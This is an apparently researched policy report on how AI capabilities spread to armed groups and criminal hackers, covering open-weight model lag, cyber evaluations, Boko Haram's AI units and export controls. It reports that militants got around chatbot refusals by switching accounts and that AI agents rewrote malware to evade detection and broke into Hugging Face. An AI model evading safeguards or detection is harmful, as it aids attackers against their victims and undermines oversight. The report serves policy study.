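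Greater efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more actors can afford it. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance, which also helps whoever was already ahead. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, described the same two effects for data and pointed out that greater efficiency doesn't change anyone's rank if everyone has the same algorithms.

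Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual who all want some new capability. The large investor gets it first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual has it, the large investor has moved on to something better. Capabilities can therefore spread to everyone while the leader stays ahead.

### What happens to a $100 million model

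Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They used results from 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI) to place 179 models on a single capability scale. They then used families of models trained in the same way to work out how much capability extra compute adds, and attributed the rest of the progress to better algorithms.

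Suppose a leader spends $100 million on compute to train a model. A follower could match that model for about $17 million a year later and $2.8 million the year after. But the leader's next $100 million buys what $600 million would have bought a year earlier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that chips also deliver about 1.3 times more computing per dollar each year, which would reduce the follower's costs to about $13 million and $1.6 million.

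The sixfold figure is very uncertain because it depends on just three families of Meta's Llama models. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall each year. An older study of the years 2012 to 2023 found a threefold fall a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated a fall of between 16-fold and 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong objected that this result was driven by a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for poor algorithms. Such models are unusually easy to match with less compute.

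The table applies these rates to the $100 million model.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $33 million | $11 million | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | $17 million | $2.8 million | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | $6.3 million | $390,000 | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | $1.7 million | $28,000 | 1.1 years |

At any of these rates, the leader keeps its advantage if both sides get the same improvements. In the data Ho and colleagues use, multiplying compute by a given factor always adds roughly the same amount of capability. A developer with $100 million therefore keeps the same lead over one with $1 million, however cheap training becomes. That lead is about 1.4 times the gap in capability between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

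In practice, the distance between leaders and followers has tended to grow because leaders have raised their spending. Pilz and colleagues report that GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leaders have also stopped publishing many of their algorithms, so followers don't get all the same improvements.

It would be years before most armed groups could afford to train a model like this. Islamic State spent thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment. Even if training costs fell sixfold each year, a $100 million model would take about five years to fall to $10,000, and the group would still need people who knew how to train it.

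### Ceilings, lock-in and released weights

Pilz and colleagues discuss several exceptions to the rule that leaders stay ahead, including a performance ceiling, beyond which better performance is either impossible or useless. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing from improving them, and everyone else catches up. Terminal guidance may have a similar ceiling, because a drone that already hits nine out of ten parked trucks can't improve much against them.

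Leaders can also keep their position after losing their technical advantage. Pilz and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all effect and give the example of Google, which built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, so that customers would find it troublesome to switch to a rival. Maven might have the same effect on the NATO allies that have adopted it, since they would have to retrain staff and reconnect their data to replace it.

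For armed groups, the most important exception is the release of a model's weights. A group with enough hardware to run a model can download one as soon as a developer with far more money publishes it, without waiting for training to become cheap. Pilz and colleagues add that the developer can't undo the release, because it has no control over the copies.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

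Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using roughly the same method. They take the best open-weight model at a given date and find when a closed model first performed as well.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has twice estimated how far open-weight models lag, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figure.

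| Source | Date | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot | 93 days |

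The choice of benchmarks probably explains most of the disagreement. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind. CAISI used some tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported, including non-public ones, and the model did much worse on those. V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on a public set of graduate-level science questions, close to the 96 per cent of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 44 per cent on a private programming test where GPT-5.5 scored 78.

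Developers can train their models on tasks that resemble public benchmarks, or even on the benchmark questions. An armed group's tasks are unlikely to resemble a popular benchmark, so the private tests are probably a better guide to what an open model would do for the group. The private tests may slightly overstate the lag, however, because testers often run open models through outside companies to keep their questions secret, and *How far behind are open models* warns that these companies sometimes run the models badly.

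The estimated lag depends on the definition of catching up too. Epoch AI's estimate was four months when it counted an open model as level if the closed one wasn't significantly better. When it required the open model to score higher, the lag rose to six months, which is closer to CAISI's estimate of eight.

The lag also shrinks when someone publishes a better open model, then grows by one day each day until the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later. If no better open model appeared before the end of January, the lag would reach 152 days, or about five months. It occasionally disappears. Epoch AI found that Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024.

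Studies disagree on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. *How far behind are open models* finds that it has grown since January 2025, while Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, find that it has shrunk. They divide the history of language models into eras and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began each one. Open models took 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and 4.8 months in the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer.

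Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models take to catch up halves with each era. But their figure of 4.8 months is for matching Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better on their tests. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, so using that model instead would put the fall at about 30 per cent rather than half.

Dborin's *Prediction* wrongly forecast that the gap would end on 3 December 2026 with the release of a frontier open model. Raschka calculated that open models still lagged by 93 days on that date.

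The same lag can also mean a larger gap in capability now. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. A model four months behind the frontier is therefore nearly twice as far behind in capability as a model with the same lag was in 2023.

### What a group could run on its own computer

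A group that wanted to keep its work secret would have to run an open model on its own hardware, and the leading open models are very large. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run open models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was 6 or 7 months on three of its four measures and about 12 on the fourth, which ranks models by users' preferences. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

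A card like this can hold a model with about 40 billion weights. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion. Its weights alone would fill 17 cards under Epoch AI's assumptions about memory, at a total cost of about $42,000. Islamic State or the Houthis could have afforded that, but a local militia in Myanmar probably couldn't. Any of these groups could instead rent computers from a cloud company, though this would leave records and require internet access.

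### Distillation

Open-weight developers can save money by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer then gets some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without paying for that training.

Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading company makes an advance, others work out how it did so, and the gap closes. They list distillation as one reason nothing stays secret for long. In Pilz and colleagues' equation, distillation gives the follower a better *f* than the leader had, because the follower gets more from the same investment. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their data, so their sixfold estimate doesn't include this saving.

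The lag figures don't show how a developer caught up, so it is hard to tell how much distillation narrows the gap. A distilled model might do well on familiar questions and worse on new ones, which would fit the difference between public and private benchmarks, but training on benchmark-like tasks would produce the same pattern. Llama 3.1 405B suggests that money can also close the gap, since Epoch AI estimates that Meta used more compute for it than OpenAI had used for GPT-4.

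Distillation works only if the follower can question the stronger model. It can't help anyone copy a model that its developer keeps to itself.

### Unreleased models

The lag estimates above compare publicly available models, but a company has a model for some time before releasing it. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Cloutier and colleagues estimate the delay for Anthropic's Claude Fable at 114 days, assuming training ended in mid-February. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a later version, Fable 5.1. If that version had the same delay, Kimi was about 207 days behind Anthropic's own researchers in December, compared with 93 days behind the public release.

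Companies may also decide never to release their best models. Epoch AI gives safety, commercial and competitive reasons for this, and warns that its figures may therefore understate the gap.

However, a company's lead becomes a military lead only if the armed forces have access to its model and put it to use within months, before open models catch up. A dispute like the one over Claude can end that access. Steckler's eight bottlenecks and the nine years that Maven took suggest that the US military would struggle to adopt a model that quickly.

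### AI that speeds up AI research

The best argument for entrenchment is that a leader could use its AI to speed up its own AI research, which is also the argument behind the dominance doctrine. Pilz and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote. Algorithms matter most here because they take less time to improve than chips, which need a factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a company can use a better training method in its next model.

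If this happens, the leader and the followers no longer improve at the same rate. Suppose open models are four months behind, and a leader suddenly doubles its speed while the open developers continue at the old speed. After a year the lag is eight months, and after two years it is 14 months. If the leader's research kept accelerating, the lag would grow faster still.

If everyone's progress accelerated, the same lag in time would be a larger gap in capability. Ho and colleagues find that frontier models improve each year by about the difference in capability between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A four-month lag is therefore about a third of that difference, but it would be more than three times the difference if progress were ten times faster. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be decisive makes sense only if progress becomes this fast.

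Some evidence suggests that the process has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that AI systems have started to automate more of the work of building their successors. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, studied this inside the company and found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) finds that public models are also quickly getting better at skills useful for AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure.

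Outsiders can't check much of METR's finding. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A company's progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing the research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd discusses an earlier jump in the capability of Anthropic's models. The company had been behind its rivals and might have caught up, or it might have used an unusually large amount of compute for one model, which it couldn't keep doing. Todd doubts that AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to progress three times as fast. Similarly, Epoch AI associates the acceleration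 in April 2024 with reasoning models and new training methods rather than with AI doing the research.

The lag estimates give little evidence that the leaders are pulling further ahead, since Raschka's figure for December is about the same as Epoch AI's for October 2025. But they don't rule it out. If a leader had gradually doubled its speed over a year, a four-month lag would have grown by less than two months, and estimates that range from 3 to 10 months are too rough to detect that. They also leave out anything the companies haven't released, where the effect should appear first.

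The leading companies might choose to slow down, which would shrink the lag if the developers of open models didn't do the same. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that companies agree on limits and not cross them until they can monitor their models better. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that developers must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight.

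### Thresholds and rank

If open models always stay eight months behind closed ones, advanced AI could still strengthen either leading states or armed groups, depending on what a group wants the model to do.

For some tasks, a model only has to be good enough. Translating a drone manual is one, and recognising a truck from 400 metres may be another. Such tasks favour diffusion, because the leaders have the capability to themselves for only eight months before open models can do them too. The leaders' models keep improving after that, but an armed group can still do the task with an open model. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* makes a similar point about programming, where an older model can be all that an experienced developer wants.

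Other tasks depend on who has the better model. Pilz and colleagues call this zero-sum competition and give the example of financial trading, where a slightly faster program can take most of the profit. In war, it could apply to hiding from an enemy's sensors or breaking into a defended network. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in breaking into networks at six to seven months. A group that attacks in September with a model as good as January's best faces a defender with September's best, and the same will be true the following year. If the better model usually wins, the group will keep losing even as its own model improves.

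A defender can turn a task of the first kind into one of the second. A drone's software may only need to recognise a truck, but if the army starts using decoys, the software has to tell trucks from decoys, and the army can keep making better ones. Ukrainian companies retrain their models for this reason. Armies in the Sahel have not yet set up even basic defences, so an old open model would probably be useful against them for longer.

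### The four questions

An armed group can have a model close to the frontier within about 3 to 10 months. Drones spread much more slowly. Islamic State started bombing from quadcopters three or four years after good consumer ones appeared, and JNIM followed seven years later. However, those dates are for attacks, while the 3 to 10 months only covers how long a model takes to become available. A group may then take years to find a military use for it.

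The model itself is free, and a large group can afford the hardware. The group will have more trouble finding people who can adapt the model to military work and the data they need to do it. A better targeting model is also worth more to an army with a thousand missiles than to a group with ten. Tucker and colleagues make a similar point about companies, that the same improvement in AI earns more for a firm that already has many customers.

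Leading states can use the lag to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest that developers could use their stronger models to find and fix weaknesses in software before weaker models can exploit them. But 3 to 10 months isn't long compared with the time it has taken to respond to drones. The coalition needed about 11 months, and the help of a siege, to bring Islamic State's drones under control, and Myanmar's army needed about three years to do the same with its opponents' drones.

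Nobody yet knows whether open-weight models have strengthened states or armed groups more. The gap between open and closed models may not matter much in many wars, because most armed groups fight governments that don't have frontier AI companies. Mali's army can download the same models as JNIM, so whichever uses them better would have the advantage.

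## What militants and criminal hackers have done with general-purpose AI

An armed group can use a model near the frontier by opening an account with ChatGPT or one of its competitors, so it doesn't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. Militants and criminals have had that access for years. How much they have gained from it depends on what they want to do. A bomber who gets advice from a chatbot still has to build the bomb and get it to the target, whereas an AI agent can carry out much of a computer attack itself.

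### Plots and attacks in which AI gave advice

Nearly three years after officials began warning about chatbots and terrorism, *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) found that terrorists had adopted generative AI slowly and mostly as an experiment. Wells, a former head of research at a UN counterterrorism body, discusses three violent incidents from 2025. In January, a person who died by suicide in an explosion in Las Vegas had used AI in planning it. In May, a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, used AI to write a manifesto and prepare for a school stabbing. In June, someone threw a homemade bomb onto subway tracks in New York and later claimed to have "used AI" to help make it.

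AI did not seem to provide anything in these cases that would have been hard to get another way, and at most one of the cases was clearly terrorism. Organised criminals had taken up AI much faster than terrorists, especially for fraud. Many AI tools are free and easy to use, so Wells doubts that a lack of skill or money held terrorists back. They may have been content with the methods they had.

Three months later, Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, reported a "notable rise" in such cases. The plotters in their database used AI to learn about explosives and avoiding detection, make pictures of the attacks they planned, and get step-by-step advice. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* lists the United States, Canada and Israel among the countries where attackers or plotters used AI.

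These findings are compatible, because Broekaert and Webber look at how often attackers used AI, while Wells asks what difference it made. Wells expected AI to turn up in more investigations anyway. Hundreds of millions of people now ask chatbots what they once typed into search engines, and a few of them will be planning attacks. A rise in such cases would be better evidence that AI helps terrorists if attackers used it more than other people their age, or if attackers who used it did more damage than those who didn't.

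Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, lists more than 30 public cases of terrorism, extremism or mass violence in which the perpetrators used AI as an assistant. It links these cases to more than 70 deaths, though many of the victims might have died even if the attackers had not consulted AI.

The organisation also asked 27 leading models almost 2,500 questions based on real terrorist use. About a third of the answers gave usable help that is not easy to find by searching. This is some evidence against Wells's view that AI offered nothing special, although the test measured the quality of the advice, not what an attacker could do with it.

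Terrorist attacks in the European Union fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. If AI were making attacks much easier, we might expect the number to rise. Police stopping more attacks wouldn't explain the fall, because the totals include failed and foiled ones. But numbers this small vary a lot from year to year, and they would hardly change if AI made a few attackers more capable. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) reports that most attacks and plots involved lone actors or small cells, and ASIS International says their methods were mostly simple.

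### Boko Haram's AI units

The best evidence that militants have done more than ask AI occasional questions comes from north-east Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement whose two main factions are ISWAP, which has attacked Nigerian bases with drones, and its rival, JAS. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises the study.

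Both factions had set up AI units behind the front line. The units managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several services, with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria. The factions' tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use these tools, so they sent questions to a commander or the unit, who asked the AI and sent back the answer.

Foreign jihadists came to ISWAP's camps to train selected commanders, and one session reportedly had 30 to 50 people. When an AI service refused a request, trained users worked around it, asked the trainers for help or switched accounts.

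Former members said AI had helped them identify captured weapons, fix faulty ones and make more powerful bombs. ADF reports that when trenches around army bases stopped ISWAP's attacks, its commanders asked AI for ways to cross them. The factions also used AI to review attacks afterwards. One fighter recalled sending 200 men into an attack in which 60 died, and said the group had learned with AI's help that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20.

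In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, Juelich said the group had adopted AI faster and more systematically than expected. That was also faster than Wells had found. UN reports from February 2026 had likewise described Islamic State and its affiliates as using AI mainly for propaganda. Earlier researchers could easily have missed a unit answering commanders' questions from a camp, because it leaves few public traces, while propaganda is easy to see online.

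The study is weaker evidence about how much AI helped. It doesn't measure how much the factions' capabilities improved, or claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. It relies on the memories of people who left, some of whom may have exaggerated. According to ADF, the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, so anything they said about later training must be second-hand. They also can't tell us what the factions have done with the much better models released since.

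### What advice can't replace

AI could make terrorism worse without giving anyone a new capability. Kempkey and colleagues break down the harm we should expect from catastrophic terrorism into three factors:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

They think AI-assisted planning will probably raise the number of attempts and the share that succeed. They are less sure that it will make attacks more severe, because practical obstacles to carrying out an attack remain. They don't estimate the size of any of these effects, but small increases can compound. If AI raised both the number of attempts and the success rate by 20 per cent, expected harm would increase by 44 per cent (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44), even if each successful attack were no worse than before.

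For many attackers, however, knowledge was never the main obstacle, because attacking someone with a knife or a car takes no instructions. Subrahmanian points out that terrorist groups tend to prefer guns, simple bombs and vehicles because they work, and because one mistake can expose a whole network. Broekaert and Clarke note that the attacker who struck New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 scouted the area with smart glasses. Cronin's theory would predict this choice, since smart glasses are cheap, easy to hide and on general sale, but the attacker killed people by driving a truck into a crowd.

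Very complex attacks require materials, equipment and practical skill that a chatbot's instructions don't provide. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but has yet to demonstrate a serious ability to use them. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, argues that terrorists have rarely used these weapons largely because they are difficult to make and deploy.

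Advice helps a group most when it already has almost everything else it needs. Boko Haram's factions have fighters, explosives and captured weapons, but probably few engineers, so good advice about a broken weapon can help them fix it quickly. One former fighter told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you" and that "AI gives you accuracy."

A lone plotter still has to obtain materials and avoid the police. The West Point article adds that using AI may leave evidence or give advance warning of an attack.

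An organised group can also cope better with poor internet access than a lone attacker can. Only 13 per cent of people in Chad used the internet in 2025, but a unit with a few laptops can answer questions for a whole camp. AI may therefore help established armed groups more than it helps the lone attackers who feature in most public cases.

More groups may follow Boko Haram. In 2007, Fishman and colleagues wondered why al-Qaeda was ignoring social media, and three years later the group was adopting it in earnest. Fishman expects AI to help militants as it has helped programmers, by making mediocre engineers good and letting people with no training build things.

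### How well open models can hack

Hacking needs far fewer physical complements. An attacker has to find a flaw in some software, write an exploit (a program that uses the flaw), and move through the victim's network to reach what they want to steal. AI agents can now attempt all of these steps. How far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models matters more for hacking than for advice, because a company can close a hacker's account but can't switch off a model running on the hacker's own computer.

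The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in the summer of 2026 using 70 short tasks and simulated computer networks, and reported the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On the short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. A full attack on that network has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

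This lag of 4 to 7 months was shorter than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured through most of 2025. But two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. AISI warned that open models might not match these gains as quickly. If the lag stayed the same, an open model would match the April models between August and November.

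In October, Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 7 months, based on GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Its developer, Z.ai, has reported results that look much closer to the frontier, as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws, and only those two beat it on a test of writing exploits.

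In July, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two tests, ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and scores how far the model gets towards a working exploit for each. The table also uses some details from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

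| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws it used to run any code it wanted | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. A low success rate can still be enough for a criminal, who can often fail and try again. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, ten attempts have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that a full attempt with GLM-5.2 cost $46, so ten attempts with Kimi K3 would cost less than $500 if its price is similar. A gang that wants money can also try many companies and rob whichever has the weakest defences, so reliability matters less to it than to a spy agency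 that wants files from one particular ministry.

One success in ten attempts is statistically consistent with a real success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The simulated network had nobody defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to it. The two institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself. They called the assessment preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

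The testers also switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3, the open model, attempted attacks despite its safeguards. The table therefore overstates how much better a criminal would do with an ordinary account for a US model than with Kimi K3, which might even be more useful.

The Decoder suggests that safeguards may also have slowed Kimi K3's development. A US official has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would see few good examples of hacking. This could explain why Kimi K3 did better on general tests, but neither the accusation nor the explanation has been proved. Even if both are right, Z.ai's results with GLM-5.3 suggest that a developer can make up some of the difference by training specifically for hacking.

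### Who has hacked with AI

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that criminals were using its models to carry out attacks as well as to get advice. But *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which OpenAI published that October, found no evidence that the company's models had given attackers new offensive capabilities.

In May 2026, Google said it had found, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the attacker was a criminal group planning to use the exploit against many victims at once. The group's mistakes probably interfered with the plan, and the maker fixed the flaw after Google reported it. According to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated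 zero-day exploit*, Google also found state-backed hackers from China, North Korea and Russia using AI to look for flaws.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hacking campaigns that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. AI agents directed or carried out most of them, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

One campaign matched public descriptions of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group with links to the Russian state. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Whenever security software detected the hackers' malicious programs, AI agents rewrote the programs until they escaped detection. The hackers often targeted drone manufacturers. They stole the complete development software for one drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it was built. Encryption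 makes the AI software in a captured drone hard to copy, as CSIS found in Ukraine, but hackers inside the manufacturer's network may be able to avoid that problem.

Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another attack, the hackers started with one stolen credential and had full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. CyberScoop also reports that Chinese undergraduates had been using Claude to run an "exploit foundry".

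Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed operations and individuals. If so, criminals and individuals have gained more than states relative to what they could do before. Russia could already pay teams of skilled hackers, so AI mainly made its work faster and cheaper. A single criminal can now run campaigns that recently needed a team. Russia is still more dangerous than that criminal because it can also use what it steals to help its army.

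Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they aren't typical. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* reports that about two-thirds of 832 banned accounts had used AI to write malicious software, but only 6.5 per cent, or about 54, had used it to help move around inside a victim's network. Most of these users still used AI more as an assistant than as an independent hacker.

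Each company can see only how people misuse its own models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and says safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to do harm. Would-be attackers may have given up, or some may have moved to models that nobody monitors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use several models for different parts of an operation. In August 2026, according to Axios, the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

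Anthropic's list of actors includes states, criminals, spyware companies and politically motivated individuals, but no insurgent or terrorist organisation. Hacking could bring an armed group money or intelligence, but so far AI has most clearly helped people who were already hackers.

### A head start for defenders

Defenders who can use the best closed models have 4 to 7 months to find and fix flaws before open models catch up, a period AISI calls "preparation time".

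But access to the strongest hacking models is limited. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it gave access only to selected security partners. By mid-October Epoch AI was ranking it as an open-weight model, so those partners seem to have had a head start of two months at most.

Finding a flaw early also helps only those who install the fix. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw is, so the attacker's model doesn't have to find it unaided.

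Suppose a company with early access finds a flaw in January and publishes a fix in March, and open models become able to find the flaw by themselves in June. An office that installs the fix within a week is safe long before June. But attackers can work backwards from the fix, so a hospital that updates its machines once a year is in danger from March, three months earlier than it would have been without the company's early access.

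A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* similarly argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Poor governments and small companies probably have the same problem, since they often lack early access and the staff to act on it.

Open models give these organisations some help. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 in its defence. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one such attack can stop millions more. But attackers can download the same public models, so relying on one gives a defender no head start.

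### The four questions

Boko Haram's factions used general-purpose AI to get quick advice on weapons and tactics. Commanders in one faction, ISWAP, began receiving training in how to use AI in 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release, whereas the group's first armed drone attack came eight years after Islamic State's drones appeared over Mosul. The factions already had the main things they needed to make use of AI, such as fighters, weapons and contacts abroad.

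AI companies responded by refusing questions and blocking accounts, but trained users could get around these measures. Nigeria's army can ask the same chatbots for advice, but there is little evidence of how either side's use has affected the fighting. ISWAP's attacks became more ambitious in 2025 and 2026, but by then it also had armed drones, and Juelich's interviewees had already left the factions. We therefore can't say whether AI made the factions stronger relative to the army.

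Criminal hackers have gained more than militants, and the evidence of their gains is better. They can use closed models immediately if they get past the safeguards, or use open models that are about half a year behind the frontier. Besides AI, they need little more than some money and an internet connection, though the group that spoiled its own zero-day exploit still lacked some skill. Their opponents can fix flaws, ban accounts and use AI themselves, but many organisations are slow to do so.

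AI has probably narrowed the gap between criminals and state hackers, and made both more dangerous to organisations with weak defences. It's too early to say whether attackers have become more successful against well-defended ones. The West Point article found in May 2026 that AI hadn't yet significantly disrupted the cybercrime business, and most of Anthropic's evidence comes from models weaker than those released that April. A second assessment should wait until criminals have had open models as strong as the April ones for some time, and defenders have had time to respond.

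## Export controls and release limits on drones and on AI

AI companies ban hackers' accounts and software makers fix flaws, but they often act only after someone has misused a model. Governments can also try to keep their enemies from getting a capability at all. Their record with drones is poor, at least against armed groups. How much better they can do with AI depends on who makes the scarce part, whether others can copy it, whether the supplier can see how customers use it, and whether the supplier can take it back.

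| | Small drones | AI chips | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the scarce part? | Mostly Chinese factories | A few firms in the US and allied countries | A few US companies | Mostly Chinese companies |
| Can others copy it? | Yes, from ordinary parts | Only slowly | Partly | Yes, at once |
| Can the supplier see its use? | Rarely | Only if it rents the chips out | Yes | No |
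| Can the supplier take it back? | Rarely | Only if it rents the chips out | Yes | No |

### Why missile rules miss small drones

The main international limits on drone exports come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement that dates from 1987 and has 35 member states. Its founders wanted to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, so the rules depend on range and payload. BIS's *What is meant by Category I, Category II and MTCR controlled missiles*, a guide from the US Commerce Department's export control agency, sets out the thresholds. A drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres is in Category I, and members should almost always refuse to export it. A drone with that range but a smaller payload is in Category II, and members decide case by case. The regime doesn't cover complete drones with a shorter range.

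A camera quadcopter carries about a kilogram and flies a few tens of kilometres at most. Crop-spraying drones like those used in Myanmar can carry much more, but not far. To control either type, the members would have to require export licences for camera drones and farm equipment.

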